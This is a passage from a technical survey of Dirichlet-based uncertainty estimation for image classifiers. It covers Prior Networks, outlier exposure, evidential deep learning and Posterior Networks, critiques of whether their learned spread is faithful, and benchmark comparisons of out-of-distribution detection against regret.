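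With reverse KL, the targets for ambiguous inputs still get closer to the target for outliers as the number of classes grows, because an ambiguous input's target divides β among the classes. If an input is equally ambiguous among 100 classes and β = 100, every parameter of its target is 2, compared with 1 for the flat target for outliers. Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, raised this kind of problem and proposed a differently shaped target for outliers.

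Their example with three classes overstates the difficulty. They compare Dirichlet(34, 34, 34) with Dirichlet(0.01, 0.01, 101.98), and the second has about twelve times lower mutual information. But the optimum of the reverse KL loss sets the parameters of the wrong classes to 1, not 0.01. The two kinds of familiar input then have nearly equal mutual information, both far below that of a flat Dirichlet. The concern is more serious with many classes. They also found that trained networks gave misclassified images lower precision than correctly classified ones.

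They solve this by pushing the parameters for outliers well below 1. Dirichlet(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has a mutual information of 0.84 nats, compared with 0.03 for Dirichlet(10, 10, 10) and 0.10 for Dirichlet(3, 3, 3). Forward KL wrongly produced this corner-heavy shape for ambiguous familiar inputs, but here the network is trained to produce it only for unfamiliar ones.

Nandy and colleagues found that putting such a target into the reverse KL loss left the parameters poorly controlled, so they designed a new loss. For a training input, it is

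−log p(y | x, θ) − (λ_in / K) Σ_k sigmoid(z_k)

Cross-entropy sets the mean of the Dirichlet, while the sum of the logits' sigmoids controls the size of its parameters, α = exp(z). For in-distribution examples, a positive λ_in rewards large logits. For outliers, the target is a uniform distribution over classes instead of the correct label, and a negative λ_out rewards small logits. A logit of 5 gives α = 148, and a logit of −5 gives α = 0.007. The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), stays between 0 and 1, whereas a reward for the precision itself would have no upper limit and would dominate the cross-entropy.

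They also tested a version with a positive λ_out, which keeps the outlier parameters at 1 or above. The following table includes outlier exposure, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2018. This method trains an ordinary softmax network to give equal class probabilities on outliers, so it doesn't learn a Dirichlet precision. The scores are the largest class probability for the plain network and outlier exposure, and mutual information for the other methods.

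| Method | CIFAR-10 vs. TinyImageNet | CIFAR-100 vs. TinyImageNet | TinyImageNet vs. CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.889 | 0.688 | 0.769 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.878 | 0.696 | 0.777 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.982 | 0.895 | 0.913 |
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 0.978 | 0.838 | 0.828 |
| New loss, λ_out positive | 0.980 | 0.922 | 0.997 |
| New loss, λ_out negative | 0.990 | 0.945 | 0.999 |

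The training outliers were CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 networks, CIFAR-10 for the CIFAR-100 networks, and 25,000 ImageNet photographs for the TinyImageNet networks. Outlier exposure beat the reverse KL Prior Network in all three columns, so most of the improvement over the plain network came from training on outliers rather than from the Dirichlet. The new loss helped considerably on the tasks with 100 and 200 classes, but it achieved much of that gain even with a positive λ_out. Making the outlier distribution multi-peaked added between 0.002 and 0.023.

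The new shape also changes which scores are usable. Differential entropy, the score recommended in 2018, had an AUROC of 0.060 on CIFAR-10 against TinyImageNet, because a Dirichlet concentrated at the corners has very low differential entropy. With a network trained this way, the score would nearly always rate out-of-distribution images as less uncertain than in-distribution ones.

### What the outliers must represent

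All these methods assume that the training outliers represent the unfamiliar inputs that the network will meet in use. The reverse KL loss makes this assumption explicit. Let p_in(x) and p_out(x) be the densities of training inputs and outliers, and γ the weight on the outlier part of the loss. The targets then average as before, and the best possible network outputs

α_k = 1 + β r(x) P(y = k | x), with r(x) = p_in(x) / (p_in(x) + γ p_out(x))

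Its precision is K + β r(x). If γ = 1, r(x) is the probability that x came from the training set rather than the outlier set, assuming both were equally likely before seeing x. With three classes and β = 100, the precision is 93 where training inputs are nine times as dense as outliers, 53 where the densities are equal, and 13 where outliers are nine times as dense.

The precision is thus the output of a classifier that separates the training set from one particular outlier set. Where the training and outlier densities are both zero, the loss doesn't constrain the precision. Training on outliers therefore shrinks the region that ordinary training leaves uncontrolled, but doesn't eliminate it. Malinin and Gales acknowledged from the start that samples from the true out-of-distribution source are unavailable, and suggested using synthetic points at the edge of the training data or a different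 real dataset instead.

A Prior Network trained on poorly chosen outliers can do worse than an ensemble trained without any. With TinyImageNet as the outlier set, Malinin and Gales's CIFAR-100 network scored 1.000 on LSUN and 0.848 on SVHN, but only 0.578 on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble scored 0.765. They attributed the low score to both the classifier and the choice of outliers. Nandy and colleagues used CIFAR-10 as the outlier set for CIFAR-100, and their reverse KL network scored 0.893 on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The test images differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the higher score is what one would expect if detection works better on images that resemble the training outliers.

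Li and colleagues showed the same dependence with a simpler detector. They trained a network on two CIFAR-100 classes, keyboards and porcupines, plus an "unfamiliar" class of cups and skyscrapers. The network assigned bottles and cans to the unfamiliar class, but it was unreliable on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than cups. They add that in a setting such as autonomous driving, the unfamiliar inputs are different each time, so no fixed collection can represent them.

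### The cost to accuracy

Broadening the outlier set can teach a network to be uncertain about inputs it should classify. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. The outliers came from TIN-597, a large set of TinyImageNet-style photographs. They measured accuracy on images that belong to the CIFAR-10 classes but look different from the training images, using the nine classes that STL-10 shares with CIFAR-10, the photographs of CINIC-10, and CIFAR-10 test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise.

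Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% under these changed conditions, and also reduced accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. It improved detection of most datasets with new classes, but not of MNIST digits, which look little like natural photographs.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on which inputs the detector should flag. Nandy and colleagues used STL-10 as an out-of-distribution test set for their CIFAR-10 networks. They therefore counted flagging a photograph of an STL-10 truck as a success, whereas Li and colleagues wanted the network to classify it as a truck.

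The targets alone need not reduce accuracy. At the reverse KL optimum, the most probable class keeps the largest parameter whenever r(x) is above zero, and the optimum for outlier exposure has the same property. However, photographs taken under changed conditions are rare or absent in the training set, so if some outliers resemble them, r(x) is close to zero and the target contains almost no information about the class.

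Li and colleagues tested outlier exposure, not Prior Networks. Unlike a softmax network, a Prior Network can output a Dirichlet that has low precision but still favours the correct class. Malinin and Gales used this for adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Their target Dirichlet had a parameter of 2 for the correct class and 1 for every other class, so the network learned to predict the correct class with a low precision that marked the image as abnormal. One could train on foggy or blurred photographs in the same way if their labels are known.

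### Outliers as evidence about labels

A posterior comes from a prior and a likelihood, but the outlier-training losses above have no obvious interpretation as the probability of observed data. An outlier has no label to predict, and it isn't clear why training on one should make the predictions of plausible parameter settings differ more. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, address this with a model of how people build image datasets.

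Curators try to exclude images that have no clear label. The students who labelled CIFAR-10 were told that wrongly including an image was worse than wrongly leaving one out, and ImageNet's creators required several annotators to agree. The model represents this process in three steps.

1. Each of S annotators independently labels an image, choosing class k with probability p_k.
2. If all S agree, the image enters the dataset with that label. The probability of this for class k is p_k^S.
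3. If they disagree, the curators reject the image, and its label is "undefined".

The probability of an undefined label is therefore

P(undefined | x, θ) = 1 − Σ_k p_k^S

If curators reject an image when its annotators disagree on the label, the probability of rejection is highest when all classes are equally probable and zero when one class is certain. With two classes and three independent annotators, it is 0.75 for an even split, 0.27 for class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.03 for 0.99 and 0.01. A network trained to assign high probability to the rejection of an image must therefore give an uncertain prediction for that image.

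This turns outliers into data with a proper likelihood, so Bayes' rule can combine them with the labelled images. Every plausible parameter setting should then give an outlier roughly equal class probabilities. Because the settings agree, data uncertainty rather than epistemic uncertainty marks the input as an outlier. Wang and Aitchison defend this with the example of a radio that someone must label as a cat or a dog. The annotator knows what the radio is, and chooses at random only because neither label makes sense.

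They tested the idea with S = 10 and an extra learned number that adjusts how common undefined labels are. They used downsampled ImageNet photographs as the rejected images and approximated the posterior with a sampling method. Every method used the entropy of the average prediction as its score.

| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Bayesian network, no outliers | Outlier exposure, one network | Curation model, Bayesian |
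|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 0.904 | 0.933 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. textures | 0.894 | 0.882 | 0.953 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN | 0.810 | 0.779 | 0.897 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. textures | 0.760 | 0.752 | 0.851 |

The combined method was clearly better than either alternative. But the comparison doesn't include a single network trained with the curation likelihood, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the posterior and how much from the new loss.

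The Bayesian justification also depends on the outliers being the kind of image that curators would have rejected. As with Prior Networks, a substitute dataset has to represent inputs that nobody recorded. ImageNet contains many photographs of dogs, which the training procedure treats as undefined even though "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class.

Wang and Aitchison state that the curation model covers only inputs without a well-defined label. Annotators would agree about a car photographed at night, so the model gives no reason to be uncertain about it. They would disagree about a photograph too blurred to tell a cat from a dog, just as they would about the radio. The model therefore does not distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, which Prior Networks were meant to do. This matters little in a carefully curated dataset, because the curators have already removed most of the ambiguous images,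 but a camera in use will keep producing them.

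## Training a network to output the distribution, without outlier examples

No outlier set can represent every input a classifier might receive, so several methods train a Dirichlet network only on labelled familiar data. These methods need another way to widen the distribution on an unfamiliar input, such as an airplane. Evidential deep learning penalises evidence for wrong classes, which pulls the prediction towards a flat Dirichlet unless the input provides evidence for the right class. The Posterior Network measures how densely the training data fill the feature space around the input, and widens the distribution where they are sparse.

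### Reading outputs as evidence

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative, such as ReLU units. They read the output e_k as the amount of evidence for class k and set

α_k = e_k + 1

so that an input with no evidence gets the flat Dirichlet. Subjective logic, a formal system for reasoning with incomplete evidence, supplies the other quantities. With K classes and precision α0, the belief in class k is e_k / α0 and the uncertainty is u = K / α0. The beliefs and u add up to 1. In their ten-class example, 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others give Dirichlet(41, 1, …, 1). The precision is 50, the belief in that class is 0.8 and the uncertainty is 0.2.

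Let y_k be 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and let μ̄_k = α_k / α0 be the average prediction. The loss for one training input is

L = Σ_k [(y_k − μ̄_k)² + μ̄_k(1 − μ̄_k) / (α0 + 1)] + λ_t KL(Dir(μ|α̃) ‖ Dir(μ|1, …, 1))

The sum is the expected squared error of a predictive categorical drawn from the Dirichlet, which equals the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance. In the penalty, α̃ is α with the correct class's parameter set to 1, so only evidence for wrong classes is penalized. The weight λ_t rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a strong penalty at the start could flatten predictions that the network would later get right. Sensoy and colleagues also tried two losses based on the logarithm, but these produced excessive evidence and were less stable.

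This loss has no term for unfamiliar inputs. The method relies on the network deriving evidence from learned patterns and on unfamiliar inputs containing few of those patterns. But the network might learn to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0, for example, and a photograph of a wheel could then receive that evidence too. Inputs far from the training data can also receive a lot of evidence, which pushes u towards 0, because the outputs of a ReLU network can keep rising as the input grows.

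The penalty also makes ambiguous inputs resemble unfamiliar ones. Suppose an input in a two-class problem has each label half the time. With λ_t = 1, the loss is lowest at about Dirichlet(1.12, 1.12), where u is 0.89, close to the value of 1 for no evidence. Sensoy and colleagues intend something like this, since they want the evidence to shrink to zero when the network cannot classify an input correctly. But we then can't use u to tell the blurred photograph from the airplane, and telling them apart was the reason for predicting a distribution.

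They trained one network on MNIST digits and tested it on letters from notMNIST, then trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. In both tests, the average prediction had higher entropy on the unfamiliar images than the predictions of any comparison method, including dropout and a deep ensemble. Accuracy on the five familiar CIFAR-10 classes was 83%, against 84% for dropout and 79% for the ensemble. However, they plotted entropies only for the unfamiliar images, so the plots do not show how well entropy distinguishes those images from familiar ones.

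### Pseudo-counts from a density model

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object that a Prior Network can output any Dirichlet parameters on inputs unlike its training data. When they trained one on MNIST with random noise as the outliers, its confidence increased far from the data. Their alternative calculates the parameters in four steps.

1. An encoder network maps the input x to a short vector of features, z.
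2. For each class c, a density model gives p(z|c), which is high where the features of that class's training examples are concentrated. The model is a normalizing flow, which reshapes a simple distribution through a series of invertible steps.
3. Multiplying the density by the number of training examples in the class, N_c, gives a pseudo-count, β_c = N_c p(z|c).
4. Adding the pseudo-counts to a flat prior gives the Dirichlet parameters, α_c = 1 + β_c.

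The last step applies Bayes' rule to a Dirichlet prior, as if the network had observed β_c labels of each class c at this input. The table gives an example with three classes of 1,000 training images each. Mutual information is in nats.

| Input | Densities for cat, dog, horse | Dirichlet parameters | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 0.1, 0, 0 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.008 |
| Blurred cat or dog | 0.05, 0.05, 0 | (51, 51, 1) | 0.009 |
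| Airplane with features far from the data | 0.00001 each | (1.01, 1.01, 1.01) | 0.263 |
| Airplane with features like a cat's | 0.1, 0, 0 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.008 |

Each density must integrate to 1, so raising it around the training features lowers it elsewhere. Charpentier and colleagues call this a limited "certainty budget". This constraint lets the model learn where to be uncertain without training on outliers.

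The method depends on the encoder mapping unfamiliar inputs to low-density regions, as in the third row. Charpentier and colleagues model the density of features instead of pixels because density models of whole images sometimes fail to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones. But the encoder learns only features that help classification, and these may not distinguish airplanes from familiar images. Shen and colleagues observed the failure shown in the fourth row when they trained a Posterior Network with two features. The density model gave high uncertainty in the empty regions, as intended, but the encoder placed the unfamiliar images among the familiar ones.

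The pseudo-counts are also not literal numbers of examples, because a density is an amount per unit of volume. If the encoder halves every feature and the flow adjusts, the classifier stays the same but the densities double once for each feature, so with six features every pseudo-count becomes 64 times as large. Training therefore sets the scale of the counts by minimising the expected log loss minus a small multiple of the Dirichlet's entropy.

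*Natural Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues, 2021) replaces the separate densities with one density for all classes. A linear layer predicts the class probabilities from the features, and the density determines how many pseudo-counts to divide among the classes. The total budget of pseudo-counts depends on the number of features, which helps the density cover larger volumes in higher dimensions. The method also works when the output is a real number or a count.

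They proved that if almost any input is multiplied by an ever larger number, the density of its features tends to zero and the prediction returns to the prior. The proof requires a ReLU encoder whose features vary independently in each linear region, and a density with bounded derivatives. The features grow linearly as the input is scaled up. This growth makes an ordinary ReLU classifier overconfident, but here it moves the features away from those of the training set, so their density falls. Like other guarantees about distant inputs, this one is of little use for ordinary photographs.

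### Why labels do not determine the spread

A classifier can learn label probabilities because the log loss and squared error are proper scoring rules, meaning their expected value is lowest at the true probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, asked whether a model can also learn a distribution over predictions from a loss on labels. Estimating such a distribution statistically would require several probability vectors sampled from it, but an input has only one vector of true label probabilities, and the training data contain only labels.

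A loss on the average prediction, such as cross-entropy, leaves the spread of a Dirichlet undetermined. Other losses, including the one Sensoy and colleagues chose, are averaged over all the predictions in the distribution. Because log loss and squared error are convex, any spread around the mean increases this average, so the best distribution is a single point however many training examples there are. Labels therefore either leave the spread undetermined or push it to zero, and only the penalty favors a larger spread.

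A coin that lands heads in 70% of tosses shows what the penalty does. Starting from a flat prior, Bayes' rule gives Beta(8, 4) after 7 heads in 10 tosses and Beta(701, 301) after 700 heads in 1,000. (A Beta distribution is a Dirichlet with two classes.) The standard deviation falls from 0.13 to 0.014. Now suppose that we instead minimise the average log loss plus λ times the KL divergence from the flat distribution. The solution is

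Beta(1 + 0.7/λ, 1 + 0.3/λ)

With λ = 0.1, the distribution is Beta(8, 4) after 10 tosses and still the same after 1,000. The penalty applies to every toss, so more data never outweigh it.

Setting λ to 1/N, where N is the number of tosses, would restore the Bayesian answer. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall with N but object that the designer would still be controlling the uncertainty through the choice of λ. With photographs, it is also unclear what N should be, because almost every image occurs only once and only some of the other images are informative about its label. The Posterior Network's pseudo-counts are meant to supply this number.

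Bengs and colleagues formalise the objection with two requirements. The expected uncertainty should fall as examples accumulate, and the distribution should converge to the true probabilities. They argue that a weak penalty violates the first and a strong one violates the second. Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs, which take the differential entropy of a single point to be zero when it is minus infinity. The theorem about weak penalties therefore fails, but the result about convergence becomes stronger, because no fixed λ above zero lets the distribution converge to a point.

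The simulation in *Pitfalls* does not test this well. For a fair coin and λ = 1, the entropy of the best distribution fell from 9.6 bits after 10 tosses to 3.2 bits after 100,000, compared with 9.97 bits for the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues cite the remaining entropy as a failure to converge. However, the values for larger samples match those obtained by applying the penalty once to the whole dataset, as Bayes' rule does. If the penalty had been applied for every toss, as in their formula, the entropy would have stayed near its maximum.

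In a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), the same three researchers conclude that no meaningful loss on labels seems to make a learner report its epistemic uncertainty faithfully. Shen and colleagues reply that this applies only to losses that compare a distribution with labels. A network can learn to reproduce a target distribution obtained in another way, such as from an ensemble.

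### The target that training sets

Shen and colleagues worked out which Dirichlet these methods produce. For a training example labelled y, the expected log loss plus λ times the divergence from the flat Dirichlet equals, up to a constant,

λ KL(p(μ|x,θ) ‖ Dir(μ|1 + 1/λ for class y, 1 for the others))

because the log loss multiplies the flat density by μ_y raised to the power 1/λ. This amounts to the reverse KL loss of a Prior Network with β = 1/λ and no outliers, so the best output is

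α_k = 1 + P(y = k | x) / λ

The same formula applies to the Posterior Network's loss if the network's encoder and densities are flexible enough. Shen and colleagues therefore argue that dividing these methods into prior and posterior networks, as Ulmer and colleagues do in their survey, does not reflect how the methods work.

The formula includes neither the number of training examples nor the density of the data, so every input in the training distribution gets a precision of K + 1/λ, whether common or rare. The table shows the result for three classes and an input whose label is certain, which means its true data uncertainty is zero.

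| λ | Dirichlet parameters | Mutual information | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (11, 1, 1) | 0.065 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | (101, 1, 1) | 0.008 | 0.10 |
| 0.001 | (1001, 1, 1) | 0.0008 | 0.015 |

The choice of λ thus determines both the epistemic uncertainty and the estimated data uncertainty. The formula assumes unlimited data and a network that reaches the minimum, but Shen and colleagues observed the same behaviour in practice. As they enlarged the training set, test accuracy rose while the average mutual information on test images stayed almost constant. The estimated data uncertainty changed with λ even though the labels stayed the same.

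The original evidential loss needs a separate analysis because its penalty leaves out the correct class. If an input's label is certain, the loss has no finite optimum, so the evidence can keep growing as long as training continues.

Jürgens and colleagues tested the learned spread against a reference distribution, the predictions an ordinary network would make if retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size. In their simulation, the input x lies between 0 and 0.5, and the probability of the positive class is 0.5 + 0.4 sin(2πx). For each training-set size, from 100 to 1,000 examples, they drew 100 datasets and trained a small network on each to obtain the reference. They then trained networks of the same design to output a Beta distribution.

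Averaging the loss over predictions, without a penalty, produced a distribution concentrated almost at a single point. Adding a penalty widened the distribution, but it still differed substantially from the reference, especially where there were no training data. Varying the penalty's strength, λ, between 0 and 0.5 did not noticeably improve the match. Jürgens and colleagues explain that the penalty acts as an "uncertainty budget", which fixes the total uncertainty over the training examples at a level that depends on λ. When they applied the loss to the average prediction instead, repeated runs on the same data gave distributions with very different spreads.

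The general theorem shows only that a mismatch occurs for at least one penalty strength and input, which is weaker than the simulation suggests. The reference is also an imperfect standard for detection, because variation between datasets can be small even on an unfamiliar input.

### Using the spread only to rank inputs

Jürgens and colleagues note that OOD detection requires only relative uncertainty, which may explain why evidential methods often do well at it. Detection doesn't require the spread to shrink with more data. A constant, narrow spread on familiar inputs would be ideal if the spread were always wider on unfamiliar ones.

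Some users of these methods now accept this criticism. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on learning from clicks on search results, treats evidential learning as a heuristic that gives a useful proxy for uncertainty. The paper combines an entropy penalty with early stopping to prevent the distribution from collapsing to a point.

Shen and colleagues suggest that evidential networks work as energy-based detectors, which score an input by log Σ_k exp(z_k), the logarithm of the softmax denominator. If α_k = exp(z_k), this score is the logarithm of the Dirichlet's precision. Energy-based training raises the score on familiar inputs and lowers it on outliers, and the reverse KL loss does almost the same with its two targets.

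Two experiments support this interpretation. On CIFAR-10, reducing λ from 0.1 to 0.0001, which only raises the target precision, generally improved the average AUROC over four unfamiliar datasets. Shen and colleagues also replaced the KL divergence with the squared difference between the logarithms of the network's and the target's parameters. Detection was about as good, so the particular Dirichlet loss seems to matter little.

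Without outliers, nothing in the loss lowers the precision on unfamiliar inputs. On two-dimensional Gaussian data, a network trained with neither outliers nor a density model could not distinguish the training region from its surroundings. But on images, the same method detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as networks that used one or the other. Jürgens and colleagues hypothesise that the scores act as estimates of density in feature space, but say this needs more research.

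Shen and colleagues recommend distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the predictions of several. They train each of the original networks on a different random subset of the data, then train a Dirichlet network to give their predictions high probability. The target now narrows as those predictions become more similar. This method and an earlier one that distils an ordinary ensemble detected unfamiliar images better than the evidential methods above, especially with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. However, the distillation loss averages over familiar inputs only, so it does not directly train the Dirichlet network to reflect how much the original networks' predictions differ on an unfamiliar input, such as an airplane.

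### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Several recent papers change how the evidence is produced or how the loss is justified. *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) converts a pretrained classifier into an evidential one. This avoids retraining, but the conversion alone does not show how much uncertainty the data leave. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) derives the loss from variational inference and adds a layer that compares features with class prototypes, to stop the evidence for all classes from growing too large. It reports better OOD detection than earlier evidential methods. Shen and colleagues already showed that a variational derivation can lead to the same fixed target, so the derivation alone does not answer their objection. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) likewise uses a generalised Bayesian posterior conditioned on a single label, whereas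 an ordinary posterior is conditioned on the whole dataset.

*Distributional Uncertainty for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Jo and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Free-Energy Posterior Network, which finds unexpected objects in road scenes. For each pixel, a normalizing flow outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the pixel is familiar. Part of the loss trains the variance to match a map of the outlier pixels. Despite its name, the method therefore needs outliers, and Kim and colleagues used 46,751 examples from the COCO photograph collection. The method does not address the objection about faithful uncertainty, because the designer's labels determine where the variance should be high.

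Adding the method to a strong existing detector also produced small gains. On the RoadAnomaly dataset, the AUROC rose from 0.957 to 0.958. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is more sensitive when unfamiliar pixels are rare, rose from 0.716 to 0.755, but the false positive rate worsened from 17.7% to 18.5%.

A more direct answer to the objection comes from Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. They derive the same fixed target as Shen and colleagues, then replace the constant 1/λ with n p(x), where n is the number of training examples and p(x) is an estimate of the input density:

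α_k = 1 + n p(x) P(y = k | x)

Carlotti and colleagues train one model to estimate the density and another, separately, to estimate the class probabilities. If both estimates converge to the truth, the Dirichlet narrows around the true label probabilities wherever the density is above zero. Where the density is zero, the correct count is also zero and the Dirichlet stays flat, as out-of-distribution detection requires. This convergence is hard to achieve for images. On CIFAR-10, they estimated the density by fitting Gaussians to 640 features of the classifier, and this estimate need not converge to the density of the images.

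The table shows the AUROC for CIFAR-10 photographs and for a classifier of galaxies and quasars that received the spectra of stars.

| Method | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | Galaxies and quasars vs. stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential deep learning | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.493 |
| Posterior Network | 0.769 | 0.776 | 0.532 |
| Density-informed pseudo-counts | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.907 | 0.963 | 0.743 |

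The new method clearly beat the older single-network methods, though this may be partly because it classifies more accurately. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 95.0%, compared with 81.7% for the Posterior Network and 75.4% for evidential deep learning. The deep ensemble did better than the new method on two of the three tests.

Carlotti and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the density estimate, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, because every input then had the same precision. Without the classifier, the AUROC hardly changed, so detection depended almost entirely on the density estimate. Removing the factor n, which makes the uncertainty shrink with more data, did not change the CIFAR-10 AUROCs, because multiplying every count by the same number preserves their order. The factor therefore addresses the theoretical objection but does not improve detection.

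## How well the scores detect unfamiliar inputs, and whether they answer that question

### The ratio an ideal detector computes

Suppose in-distribution inputs have density p_in(x), OOD inputs have density p_ood(x), and a detector may wrongly flag at most 5% of in-distribution inputs. Flagging a small region around x adds false positives in proportion to p_in(x) and catches OOD inputs in proportion to p_ood(x). By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the detector therefore catches the most OOD inputs if it flags the regions where the ratio p_ood(x) / p_in(x) is highest, until it reaches the 5% limit. The same is true for any limit, so scoring inputs by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

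Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the ratio depends only on the two input densities, not on labels, label noise or the classifier's predictions.

The ratio depends on which unfamiliar inputs the detector receives. In a one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues, familiar inputs follow a standard Gaussian and unfamiliar ones follow a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1, so the ratio is exp(2x − 2). An input at x = −3 is very rare in training, but its ratio is only 0.0003 because it is far rarer among the unfamiliar inputs. The ideal detector therefore does not flag it, although D'Angelo and Henning's definition would count it as OOD because it is unlikely under the training distribution.

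A Prior Network trained with the reverse KL loss ranks inputs by this ratio, with its training outliers as the unfamiliar inputs, because its optimal precision falls as the ratio rises. A density estimate such as Carlotti and colleagues' pseudo-counts gives the best ranking if the unfamiliar inputs are spread evenly over the input space.

### Mutual information as expected regret

The mutual information score estimates something else. If the labels at an input follow the probabilities p and a model predicts q, its regret is its expected log loss minus H(p), the loss of the best possible prediction, p itself:

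−Σ_k p_k log q_k − H(p) = Σ_k p_k log(p_k / q_k) = KL(p ‖ q)

A Bayesian predictor has no access to p, but if parameter setting θ were correct, p would equal that setting's prediction μ. The predictor outputs μ̄, the average of μ over the posterior, so its regret would be KL(μ ‖ μ̄). Averaging this regret over the posterior gives E[KL(μ ‖ μ̄)], which is the mutual information, so the score is the predictor's expected regret under its own posterior.

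The regret depends on the loss. In an example from Paplhám and colleagues, a photograph's true probability of "cat" is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.55. The regret is 0.29 nats under log loss and 0.245 under squared error summed over both classes. It is zero if the loss depends only on the predicted class, because the model still chooses "cat". For a regression model under squared loss, the expected regret is the posterior variance of the predicted mean.

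The training density affects the expected regret only through the posterior. If the data determine the function everywhere, the expected regret is zero even where p_in(x) is zero. For an input from a new class, the regret itself is undefined, because an airplane, for example, has no true probabilities over cat, dog and horse. We can still compute an expected regret for the airplane, but only by assuming that one of the model's parameter settings gives its correct label probabilities.

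### A problem in which every quantity is known

Paplhám and colleagues built a one-dimensional regression problem to compare the scores exactly. The inputs lie between 0.01 and 1. The true function oscillates quickly on the left, where there is little noise, and slowly on the right, where the noise variance reaches about 4. They cut the training density to 2% of its normal value in a gap around x = 0.4. They then fitted a Bayesian linear regression to 50 training points. The model used the correct noise variance and could represent the true function exactly.

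They then used a uniform density for the OOD inputs and selected the 20% of inputs with the highest value of each score. The inputs with the highest density ratio were where training data were sparse, those with the highest true regret were where the predictor was wrong, and those with the highest total expected loss were in the noisy region. They measured overlap as the number of inputs in both selections divided by the number in either. Among the density ratio, the true regret and the mutual information, no pair overlapped by more than 0.35, so any two of these selections shared at most about half their inputs.

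The formula for mutual information in this model shows one reason for the difference:

I = ½ log(1 + v(x) / σ²(x))

Here v(x) is the posterior variance of the function and σ²(x) = 4x⁴ + 0.001 is the noise variance. If v(x) were 0.05 at two inputs, the mutual information would be 1.80 nats at x = 0.1 but 0.20 at x = 0.4, in the middle of the gap. A noisier label carries less information about the function, so the score falls. The density ratio does not depend on the noise.

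This is a single constructed problem, with regions chosen to make the scores diverge. It shows that the scores can select different inputs even with a correct model and exact inference, but not how often they do so on real data.

### Fourteen methods on photographs

Researchers can rarely measure regret on real datasets, because each image usually has only one label. CIFAR-10H is an exception, with about fifty human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Paplhám and colleagues used the proportions of these labels as the true probabilities. They trained ResNet-18 networks with fourteen uncertainty methods and tested each method's epistemic score in two ways.

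For detection, they measured the AUROC against CIFAR-100 (near-OOD) and against digits, house numbers, textures and scenes (far-OOD). For regret, they accepted the test images in order of increasing score and tracked the average regret of the accepted images. They rescaled the area under the resulting curve so that 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 is a random one. The table shows eight of the methods. DDU fits a density to the internal features of one network, and SWAG fits a Gaussian to the parameter settings that a network passes through late in training.

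| Method | AUROC, near-OOD | AUROC, far-OOD | Regret area (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.902 | 0.929 | 0.478 |
| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.438 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.872 | 0.907 | 0.476 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.153 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, rate 0.5 | 0.837 | 0.893 | 0.557 |
| Posterior Network | 0.837 | 0.888 | 0.576 |
| SWAG | 0.822 | 0.836 | 0.246 |
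| Natural Posterior Network | 0.256 | 0.219 | 1.858 |

SWAG ranked second of fourteen on regret but eleventh and twelfth on the two detection tests. Across all the methods, the rank correlation between regret and detection was 0.18 for near-OOD images and 0.04 for far-OOD images (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Chance variation between training runs does not explain these low correlations, since two runs of the same test gave correlations above 0.9. The correlation between the near-OOD and far-OOD rankings was 0.92.

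The disagreement was less extreme elsewhere. With two other losses on CIFAR-10H, the correlations between regret and detection ranged from 0.22 to 0.53. On APPA-REAL, a set of face photographs, each with several people's guesses of the subject's age, they were 0.64 and 0.47. On DCIC, a suite of eight smaller image datasets with repeated labels, the median correlation was 0.21, excluding three datasets with unstable rankings.

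The regret ranking depends on how it is scored. Evidential deep learning had the best rescaled area but the worst raw one, because it ordered its predictions well but their regrets were large. Under squared error, it fell from first to thirteenth. The regret test also uses only familiar images, so a method that does badly on it could still estimate high regret on unfamiliar ones.

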